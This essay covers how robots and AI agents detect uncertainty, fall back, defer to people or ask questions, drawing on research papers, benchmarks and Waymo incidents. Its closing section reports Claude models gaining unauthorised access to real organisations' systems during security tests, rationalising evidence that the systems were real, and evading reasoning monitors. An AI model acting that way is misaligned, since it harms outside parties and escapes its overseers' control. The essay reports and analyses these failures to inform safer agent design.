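UNISafe can keep a robot out of unfamiliar territory, which is essential if the first step may be irreversible. But it depends on the ensemble disagreeing, and it can treat harmless novelty as a failure. The error-based filter responds to evidence that the model is wrong and lets the robot enter unfamiliar places where its predictions hold up. However, it can respond only after at least one error, and the fallback must still work at that point. The fallback policy learned from the same faulty model, so triggering it earlier doesn't ensure it will work on ice.

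A third approach is to be pessimistic before any error occurs. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) trains a safety filter against the worst next state that is still plausible. The method, LUCID, searches for bad outcomes near the world model's prediction and excludes those that an OOD detector flags as implausible. In a simulated task where an arm had to slide one block onto another with unknown mass and friction, failures fell from 54% with no filter to 19%, and successes rose from 44% to 73%. On a real arm, failures fell from 44% to 13%.

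The OOD detector's limit on pessimism was essential. When Seo and Bajcsy removed the detector from the simulated block task, the filter predicted impossible accidents, and the arm never succeeded but still failed in 43% of attempts. In a simpler test with a car, the filter classified 76% of safe states as unsafe without the detector, compared with 2% with it. LUCID can prepare for more or less friction if the training data cover that range, but the same limit may cause it to rule out a fall on ice as implausible if the data contain nothing like it.

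The courtyard robot could use disagreement to decide whether to enter the surface and prediction error to decide whether to continue. It stays off the glossy surface if the ensemble's predictions disagree. If they all treat the surface as ordinary wet stone, the robot can start across, but only slowly enough to react in time. If it compares prediction and observation ten times a second and moves at 1 metre per second, it travels 10 centimetres before the first comparison and then needs about a metre to stop on ice. That is too late if the ground begins to slope dangerously 50 centimetres from the edge. At 0.6 metres per second, the robot would stop after about 43 centimetres, so it has to slow down before any prediction error appears.

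## Handing the decision to a person

A robot that has backed away from the glossy surface is safe, but it still has a parcel to deliver. It can send a picture to a person and ask whether to cross. As with a second look, an answer that is right 95% of the time adds 3.1 to the expected payoff on a flagged surface, while a much less accurate one may add nothing. If each minute of waiting reduces the payoff by 0.5, even the 95% accurate answer stops being worthwhile after about six minutes. The person therefore has to judge the surface more accurately than the robot and reply quickly. The robot also has to notice that it needs help.

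### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, present KnowNo, a method for robots that use a large language model to plan from spoken or written instructions. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo handles such an instruction in four steps:

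1. The language model reads a text description of the scene and proposes four possible next actions. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probability for each letter from A to E becomes the confidence f(y) in option y. Scoring the full sentences instead would let their length affect the result.
3. KnowNo keeps every option with f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂. Conformal prediction sets q̂ using scenarios for which the right option is known.
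4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

Suppose q̂ is 0.7, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.3 to stay in the set. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot asks. If the instruction mentions plastic and the model gives that bowl 0.95, the robot goes ahead.

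The person can pick the right option from any set that contains it, so the robot chooses wrongly only when the set leaves it out. KnowNo can therefore guarantee a success rate of at least 1 − ε, where the user picks ε. For tasks with several steps, it calibrates on the lowest confidence that the right option received at any step, much like the whole-run thresholds described earlier. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label.

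In tests of KnowNo, one real robot sorted food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and another moved and threw away objects in an office kitchen. The table compares KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options until their total confidence passes a fixed level, and with a robot that never asks for help.

| Task and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
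|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | Tuned to match | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | Tuned to match | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for choosing the right plan on both tasks, but on the sorting task the robot asked a question in nearly every trial to reach a target of only 75%. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less. In the kitchen, the share of completed tasks was 11 percentage points below the share of right plans, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses.

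KnowNo's guarantee still holds with a weaker language model, but the system asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it had to ask for help in 86% of scenarios to do so.

Later work extends the method to teams. If three robots can each take 10 actions, a planner that treats them as one robot has 1,000 combinations to consider. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), the robots choose in turn, so each considers only its own 10 actions and what the others have already chosen. When a robot is unsure, the team can first try a different order, and it asks a person only after a set number of attempts. This led to fewer requests for help than the single-planner version, and the person can see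 which robot is unsure.

### Why the guarantee weakens when help matters most

KnowNo's guarantee holds for new scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. An unfamiliar scenario may come from a different distribution, and the language model can then give a wrong action a high probability, such as 0.95. Only that action stays in the set, so the robot doesn't ask for help. The fifth option helps only if the model gives it enough probability when the other four are poor.

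The overall success rate may hide this. If 2% of scenarios are unfamiliar and half of those fail, a success rate of 85% falls only to 84.3%.

The model also receives the scene only as a text description. Ren and colleagues give this as the main limitation, since the guarantee assumes that the text fully describes the objects. If an object detector reports a bowl with a metal rim as "ceramic bowl", the instruction no longer looks ambiguous. In the courtyard, a description that says "wet stone" would leave the robot with no reason to ask the question it should ask.

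### Learning when the person knows better

KnowNo asks when the model is unsure, without considering whether the person is likely to know the answer. Learning to defer takes this into account. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, survey this approach alongside the rejection rules described earlier. If g(x) is 1 when the system asks and 0 when it doesn't, learning to defer minimises

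R = E[(1 − g(x)) ℓ_M + g(x) ℓ_H],

where ℓ_M is the loss from the model's answer and ℓ_H is the loss from the person's answer, including the cost of asking. The best rule is to ask when the person's expected loss is lower than the model's.

Suppose each error adds 1 to the total loss and each question to a person adds 0.05. The table shows three images from a delivery robot, with made-up error rates. It compares learning to defer with having the robot ask a person whenever the model's chance of error is above 20%.

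| Image | Model's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Uncertainty rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare hides the surface | 30% | 30% | Ask | Don't ask |
| New coating that local staff recognise | 30% | 5% | Ask | Ask |
| Handwritten warning sign | 15% | 1% | Don't ask | Ask |

The robot asks a person two questions under either rule, but the expected loss over the three images is 0.60 for the uncertainty rule and 0.46 for learning to defer. A person who sees the same glare can't help with the first image. The robot still shouldn't simply trust its model on that image, since it can move its camera or take the detour.

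To learn a rule for when the model should hand a decision to a person, a designer needs examples of the person's answers, but Ruggieri and Pugnana note that these usually cover only a small sample of inputs. The designer can also train the model and the rule together. A model that does well on average may be the wrong one to pair with a person, because its accuracy matters only on the inputs it doesn't hand over.

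Distribution shift also affects learning to defer, because the system has to estimate how accurate the person is and may have no record of how well remote staff recognise ice. A robot can use this method to choose which familiar problems to hand over, but it still needs a separate detector for unfamiliar ones.

A person's answers can also make later questions unnecessary. In the adaptive version of Filos and colleagues' driving method, the car asks an expert driver for help when its models disagree too much, then updates the models with the response. But the car won't ask for help if the models agree on a wrong path.

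### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

An agent cannot rely on ordinary trial and error when some mistakes are permanent. Two theoretical papers examine whether it can instead learn safely by consulting a mentor.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole series of decisions. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding it at decision t, the agent tries to maximise the product

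μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

A small risk at each step adds up quickly. An agent that has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 1,000 decisions has only a 37% chance of avoiding it altogether.

They first prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Doing better requires two assumptions. The mentor's action in one situation must remain nearly as safe in similar situations, and the mentor's behaviour must be simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. The agent can then ask whenever it is considering an action that the mentor has not taken in a similar situation. As the number of decisions grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks approaches zero.

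The first assumption depends on how the robot judges similarity. If it compares situations by appearance, it will treat the mentor's decision to cross wet stone as a precedent for crossing ice that looks the same.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps a set of plausible world models and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It can also let a mentor act instead. If the agent is pessimistic enough, with high probability it never causes an event of a kind that has not happened before. Its performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The proof requires the agent's initial collection of models to include the true environment, so it would not cover a delivery robot that meets ice but has no model of it. The agent is also idealised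 and would need far too much computation to build.

Both results compare the agent with its mentor, so neither protects it from a mentor who makes bad decisions. They also assume the mentor is available whenever the agent asks, but a company with hundreds of robots has to share a limited number of people among them.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Many driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at dark traffic lights or in traffic lanes.

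Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. On the day of a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. This created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

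At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said that the cars coped with the early part of the outage but made more requests as it continued into the evening. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 cars entered the affected area and that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, so some cars must have stopped more than once. A summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stoppage as a separate car.

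According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, calling its hotline for first responders 31 times and spending 53 minutes on hold during one call.

Waymo suspended the service that evening and told its cars to park. Its main technical remedy was to send the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders.

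Outside experts criticised the company's planning more than the cars' driving. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars ran into trouble. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the former federal safety adviser Missy Cummings said the outage was not a rare case, because California often loses power. Other experts quoted in the article suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, but Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

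In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to where the cars waited, arguing that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, may not deserve to be classified as one that can reach safety without human help. He also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered requests could have mattered.

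A car stopped in a junction has not reached a recovery set in the sense of the previous section. If a person may take 20 minutes to answer, the car should ask while it still has somewhere safe to wait.

### How many operators a fleet needs

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of remote workers on duty worldwide in February 2026 at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This may be plenty on an ordinary day, because cars need help at different times, but in an outage hundreds of them need help with the same problem at once.

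As an illustration, suppose 800 cars each send ten requests for help an hour, and an operator takes one minute to answer each one. That makes 8,000 requests an hour, and one operator can answer 60, so the company needs about 133 operators. If it has only 30, they answer 1,800 requests and fall another 6,200 behind every hour.

The queue's growth would slow, because a stopped car sends no new question until an operator answers its last one. If each car drives for six minutes between questions and 30 operators release 30 cars a minute, the queue levels off with only about 180 cars moving and the other 620 stopped, each for about 20 minutes. If the whole fleet started out moving, more than 550 cars would be stopped within 15 minutes.

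A company could hire enough staff for the worst day, but most would have little to do on other days. Reducing the number of questions has a larger effect. If the cars asked once an hour instead of ten times, 14 operators could keep up. Waymo's outage information may do this by giving every car the answer to a question that many would otherwise ask separately. But a mistake in shared information also reaches every car.

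A fleet operator also has to watch for many requests arriving at once. A rule may meet its target of sending 2% of decisions to a person over a year even if most of those decisions arrive on one evening. When the queue grows too long, the operator can stop sending cars into the affected area, which is close to what Koopman recommended.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

Even a prompt answer from a person can make things worse. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car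 drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The car was right to stop, and continuing to wait would have been safer than asking. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover cases like this because it holds only if people answer correctly. A system that learned when to defer could allow for human mistakes, but only if its designer recorded how often remote workers misjudge questions like this one.

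Waymo describes a remote worker's answer as advice that the car can reject. Senator Markey's office (2026) reports that every driverless-car company it questioned said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. Rejecting bad advice is also difficult in principle, because a car that could recognise a wrong answer might not have needed to ask. A partial solution is to require more evidence before accepting permission to proceed than before accepting an instruction to wait. For example, a car that detects what may be a flashing stop arm could require a second person to confirm that it may pass.

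### Cars that did not hold back

During the outage, cars waited at junctions they could often have crossed. In 2026, Waymo cars also made the opposite mistake by driving into closed freeway lanes.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the first incidents. On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The filing attributes the defect to the cars failing to recognise the construction zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

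Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed a car that might be in one. The company also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed on June 25.

The problem then returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes how another car tried the next day to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

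California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesperson said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway trips in its other cities too. Later that month, it issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. As of November 30, it had no final fix, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

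More remote workers would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they can't help a car that doesn't request advice. The recall filing's account of the spring incidents mentions no such request before a car entered a closure. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request, and one that recognises the zone but gives priority to another hazard may not send one either.

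A car can also detect a danger and still not respond safely. Another Waymo filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerns cars that slowed but did not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on faster roads.

How readily a car asks for help has to depend on the situation, because no single threshold would solve both problems. Asking less often would have shortened the queue during the outage without helping a car about to enter a closed lane, and asking more often might catch some of those cars but would make the next queue longer. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, a car can usually treat the junction as a four-way stop, and waiting there obstructs others. At a row of cones, going ahead can endanger construction workers, so the car should slow down and stay out of the lane before it asks for help.

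## Applying the responses to language-model agents

Language-model agents use software tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server by deleting the old backups. The agent finds two folders that fit the description and predicts that deleting the larger one will complete the task, but as in the courtyard, the prediction may be wrong.

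The company will find it hard to tell whether this task is OOD. Developers rarely publish the training data of large language models, so the company can't measure how far its server is from that data. The request may also use ordinary words to describe a folder arrangement the model has never encountered. So detectors based on distance or density are of little use here, although the company can still calibrate a threshold on its own past tasks.

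Unlike the courtyard robot, a software agent can often try an action before committing to it. For example, it can run a command on a copy of the files and measure its prediction error before it touches the originals. It can also undo most edits. The main actions it can't undo are deleting the only copy of something, sending a message, making a payment and publishing.

| Response | Software form | In the backup example | Main weakness |
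|---|---|---|---|
| Look again | Read before writing | Check the dates and contents of both folders | The files may not show which backup someone still needs |
| Look again by testing | Dry run, or a trial on a copy | List the files the command would delete | The copy may differ from the live system |
| Revise the plan | Repair the plan or make a new one | Compress the backups instead | The new plan may rest on the same mistake |
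| Branch | Make a reversible change and finish later | Move the folder elsewhere and delete it after a month without complaints | Problems may appear after the month is over |
| Fall back | Restore a checkpoint, or stop | Put the folder back | A checkpoint cannot recall an email or a payment |
| Ask | Put a question to the user | Ask which folder to delete | The user may be slow, or may not know |

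A checkpoint, a saved state that the agent can restore, can raise the acceptable risk of a mistake. Suppose a correct deletion is worth 10, handing the job back to a person is worth 6, and deleting the wrong backup is worth −1,000. By the threshold formula used for the courtyard, the agent should delete the folder only if the chance of a mistake is below about 0.4%. If a checkpoint reduces the damage from a mistake to −5, the threshold rises to about 27%.

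Stopping is safer for most software agents than for a drone or a car, because files stay as they are while the agent waits. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so it should make a checkpoint before it starts.

### Coding agents that forecast each step

Most coding agents find out what a command does by running it. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to write a forecast first. Before each action, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast, and a decision to trust the forecast or abstain. The agent forecasts whether the command will finish without an error and, if the action runs a test, whether the test will pass.

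On steps where a test gives a clear result, the agent earns a small reward or penalty for its decision:

| Decision and outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Trust, forecast correct, command ran without an error | +0.05 |
| Trust, forecast correct, command ended in an error | 0 |
| Trust, forecast wrong | −0.0625 |
| Abstain | −0.02 |

If the command runs without an error and the forecast has a probability p of being correct, trusting the forecast earns 0.05p − 0.0625(1 − p) on average. This is better than abstaining when p is above about 38%, and positive when p is above about 56%. Ge and colleagues deliberately set the first threshold below the second so that, as its forecasts improved, the agent would give up the habit of abstaining it had picked up early in training. But a forecast with a 40% chance of being right is a poor basis for an irreversible action. The courtyard robot needed a 92% chance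 of success before crossing.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model imitated 12,500 successful solutions to 6,729 programming tasks. A program filled in the forecasts from what had happened when each command ran, and a fixed rule marked every step that ran a test as "abstain". In the second, the model made eight attempts at each task and learned from whether each attempt solved it, whether each forecast was correct, and the rewards in the table. To judge single steps, the method compared steps that came from different attempts but had the same forecast.

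The table shows the share of real software problems in SWE-bench Verified that agents solved in one attempt. The columns show model size in billions of parameters, and every agent had both stages of training.

| Agent | 7 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 24.4% | 41.8% | 51.0% |
| Summary of past steps, no forecast | 25.2% | 43.4% | 52.4% |
| ANTE | 27.2% | 46.2% | 57.2% |
| ANTE, with alternatives when in doubt | 28.6% | 48.6% | 57.8% |

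About half of the largest model's 6.2-point gain came from making forecasts and learning from their errors, since a version without the rewards for trusting or abstaining reached 54.2%. The largest model's forecasts about tests went from 44% to 69% accurate during the second stage, so nearly a third were still wrong at the end.

During training, an agent that answers "abstain" still carries out the action. The last row of the table adds a procedure in which an agent that abstains or predicts a failed test writes three alternative actions, scores the original and the alternatives by their forecasts, and carries out the best of the four. On average, this used about 1.6 times as much text as a single attempt, compared with 4.1 times for four complete attempts. In the largest model, though, the gain of 0.6 points was smaller than the variation between runs.

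An action scores 3 points if the agent predicts that a test will pass, 1 if it expects no test result and 0 if it predicts a failure, plus 1 if it expects the command to run without an error. Writing a script to reproduce a bug is useful, but it scores only 1 because the agent expects the script to fail. Opening another file scores 2, so the procedure can lead the agent to choose that instead of gathering the evidence it needs.

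The forecast also leaves out most of what makes an action dangerous. A command that deletes the wrong backup can run without an error and pass every test. A version of ANTE for such tasks would have to forecast which files will change and whether the agent can restore them. It would also need a way to stop or ask, because the current procedure always carries out one of the four actions.

### Repairing a plan or starting again

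When a step fails, an agent can repair its plan or make a new one. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared three ways of doing this for travel itineraries after a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable:

- **Full replanning:** A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a constraint solver builds a new itinerary without trying to keep the old one.
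- **Hierarchical repair:** A planner without a language model treats the itinerary as a tree of tasks and subtasks. It replaces the part that failed, and moves up to a larger part if that doesn't work.
- **Local editing:** A language model adds, replaces or deletes single items.

Of the 500 cases with one disruption, 125 had no valid solution, and the right answer was to report this. All 200 cases with several disruptions at once had a solution. For the two methods that use a language model, the table shows results for the best-performing model.

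| Method | Success, one disruption | Success, several disruptions | Items changed per successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 97.0% | 93.0% | 6.6 and 9.1 |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 89.0% | 1.0 and 2.2 |
| Local editing (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 88.6% | 75.5% | 1.0 and 2.2 |

With several disruptions, full replanning solved the most cases, but it replaced many bookings that were still valid. With one disruption, hierarchical repair did almost as well and changed far less. Hierarchical repair usually took about two seconds, but with several disruptions it reached its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 cases.

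Local editing was the weakest method overall, but it did best when a flight and an attraction were both unavailable, solving 46 of 50 cases. When both methods used DeepSeek V4 Flash, local editing recognised all 125 impossible cases and full replanning recognised 85. This gave local editing a higher overall success rate even though it repaired fewer itineraries. An agent that cannot recognise an impossible task may keep making changes until it runs out of time.

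The methods differed in more than how much of the plan they changed, so the results don't isolate the effect of repair. The disruptions were also artificial, and all the impossible cases involved the same kind of hotel conflict.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, offers a theory of the choice. Repair is best when little of the plan depends on the broken step, and replanning is best when much of it does. If even a new plan would be worth less than giving up or asking a person, the agent should not replan. The damage spreads along dependencies, because every step that relied on the broken one needs another check. For a plan of n steps in which R pairs of steps depend on each other, directly or indirectly, a failure at a random step means checking

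1 + R/n

steps on average, including the broken one.

In a plan of 12 steps that each depend on the one before, a failure leaves an average of 6.5 steps to check, including the failed step. If the same 12 steps form three separate chains of four, the average is 2.5. Suppose replanning is better once more than four steps need checking. A failure at any of the first eight steps of the single chain would then justify replanning, but no single failure in the separate chains would. An agent can therefore make its plan less fragile by keeping independent parts separate.

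Tewari also applies a penalty to each change of plan, because other people may rely on the old version. If making a new plan uses no resources, this penalty is the only reason to keep a worse one. For a traveller, it could include cancellation fees and having to get an employer's approval again. Tewari, who is at the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, presents theory with no field data. The numerical checks test whether the results follow from the model's assumptions, not whether real agents meet those assumptions.

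### Noticing that information is missing

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models hold back on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as written. In one, a dog's prescription is given in milligrams per kilogram, and the model is asked how much to give her but isn't told her weight. A good response would point out that the weight is missing.

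AbstentionBench tested how well 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama 3, abstain from answering unanswerable questions. Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. Letting them reason for longer generally reduced abstention further. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer. Instructing models to watch for unanswerable questions helped. Much newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

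Later studies also found that models can detect a problem and still fail to respond to it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still failed to abstain. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced an agent's task with meaningless text and let it either act or ask what the task was. Some responses acknowledged that the task was missing and then acted anyway. In these cases the agent needs a rule that connects detection to a response, and a better detector would not help.

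### Whether agents ask

An agent should sometimes look up missing information itself instead of asking the user. *EA-Bench* (2026) distinguishes facts that an agent can recover from the available files from conflicts that only the user can settle, such as two instructions with no indication of which takes priority. In the backup example, the agent can look up the age of each folder, but it has to ask whether the accounts department still needs one of them.

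*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise gaps of the second kind. In each of its 300 programming and database tasks, three to five essential details are missing, vague or contradicted. The agent cannot find these details by searching, but a simulated colleague will supply one if the agent asks about it. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

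| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, all details given | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop looks especially steep because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it resolved each one independently at that rate, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task only 14% of the time. The two GPT models had trouble even with individual gaps, resolving between 14% and 27% of them.

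The results also show why an agent should read before it asks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Many gaps become visible only when the agent examines the files. But an agent that starts work may also commit to a guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of long office tasks with missing information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A sensible order is to read, then ask, and only then take steps that are hard to undo.

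More recent models still rarely ask questions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its commands. When information was unclear or missing, the models asked a question in 26.6% of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. The harness affected this rate more than the model did, so a designer may be able to get an agent to ask more often without retraining the model.

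| Information given | Finished the task | Followed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually stopped the agent from finishing, so the user would at least notice a problem. Missing rules hardly affected whether the agent finished, but it nearly always did something the user had meant to forbid, such as reading protected data. This is partly because the test counted violations of rules that nobody had told the agent about. Still, an agent can ask what it may access before it opens something sensitive.

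No one answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so asking could lower an agent's score. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if each question had brought them all the missing information. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing, because the agents rarely asked about the rules.

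When agents ask questions, they often ask the wrong ones. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated a computer for simulated users who left some of their wishes unstated. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked questions in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions asked across all models and tasks, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 24% were about something the user had left out. Rewarding agents simply for asking more would probably produce more of these unnecessary questions.

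An agent should also consider the stakes when deciding whether to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for running software systems, with tasks based on documented incidents and known software behaviour. Agents often acted on the wrong target when the instruction did not clearly identify the right one, and signs of potential damage had little effect on whether they went ahead. KnowNo's rule for asking also does not depend on the stakes of each action, unless the designer sets a stricter target for dangerous ones. A harness could treat dangerous actions more strictly by always requiring confirmation before an agent deletes, sends, pays or publishes.

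### A false premise that survived the evidence

An agent's information may also be wrong rather than missing. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, three of which it analysed in detail, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The exercises were fictional, and the models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that the test environments were connected to the internet.

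In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic later showed the output of each of its actions to separate copies of the same model, without the rest of the history. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described them that way in only about 1% of cases. It could recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it to fit its existing belief that its surroundings were simulated.

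The initial belief was reasonable, since the instructions supported it. Suppose an agent starts 99% sure that it is in a simulation and makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely on a real system as in a simulation. The odds that the system is real rise from 1:99 to about 10:1. But if the agent explains each observation as a sign of an unusually detailed simulation, it treats the observation as equally likely either way, and the odds don't change. Zollicoffer and colleagues' agent could recover when a good camera image arrived, but an agent that explains away every surprise can't use new observations to correct its belief.

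Even a small chance that the systems were real was reason enough for the agent to stop. During a replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was a real outside system, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. If completing the exercise is worth 1, stopping is worth 0 and harming a real organisation is worth −1,000, the agent should stop whenever the probability that the target is real exceeds about 0.1%.

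At one point in the replays, clearer signs that the system was real raised the share of responses saying the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful action about 45% of the time with or without those signs. An unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the model from continuing on its original route, although in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

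The other two incidents had different causes. An internal research model did look again, testing whether its surroundings were real, but it misread the results. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Looking at the target again would not have corrected that assumption, because the question was whether the model had permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the action, the model went ahead much less often.

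Stopping to ask before acting on any system the task does not name is the response that fits all three cases. The people running the test could have said at once whether a system was real and whether it was part of the exercise. Waiting would have done little harm, since nothing in a test requires immediate action. But an agent needs some way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the research model's case and offered it a way to end the task without a penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of losing access to its original target. When the offer came later, while the model was debating whether its surroundings were real, the model stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time.

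Reminders also worked best just before the model acted. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the task's limits came immediately before its next step, but in 40% when the message came three turns earlier. A harness should therefore repeat the limits before each consequential action instead of stating them once at the start.

A second opinion is more useful if it doesn't start from the agent's assumptions. Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated. A fresh copy that sees only the latest output might have flagged the incident, although a designer would first have to check how often it flags actions in real simulations. Controls that block harmful actions directly did better, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened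 if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

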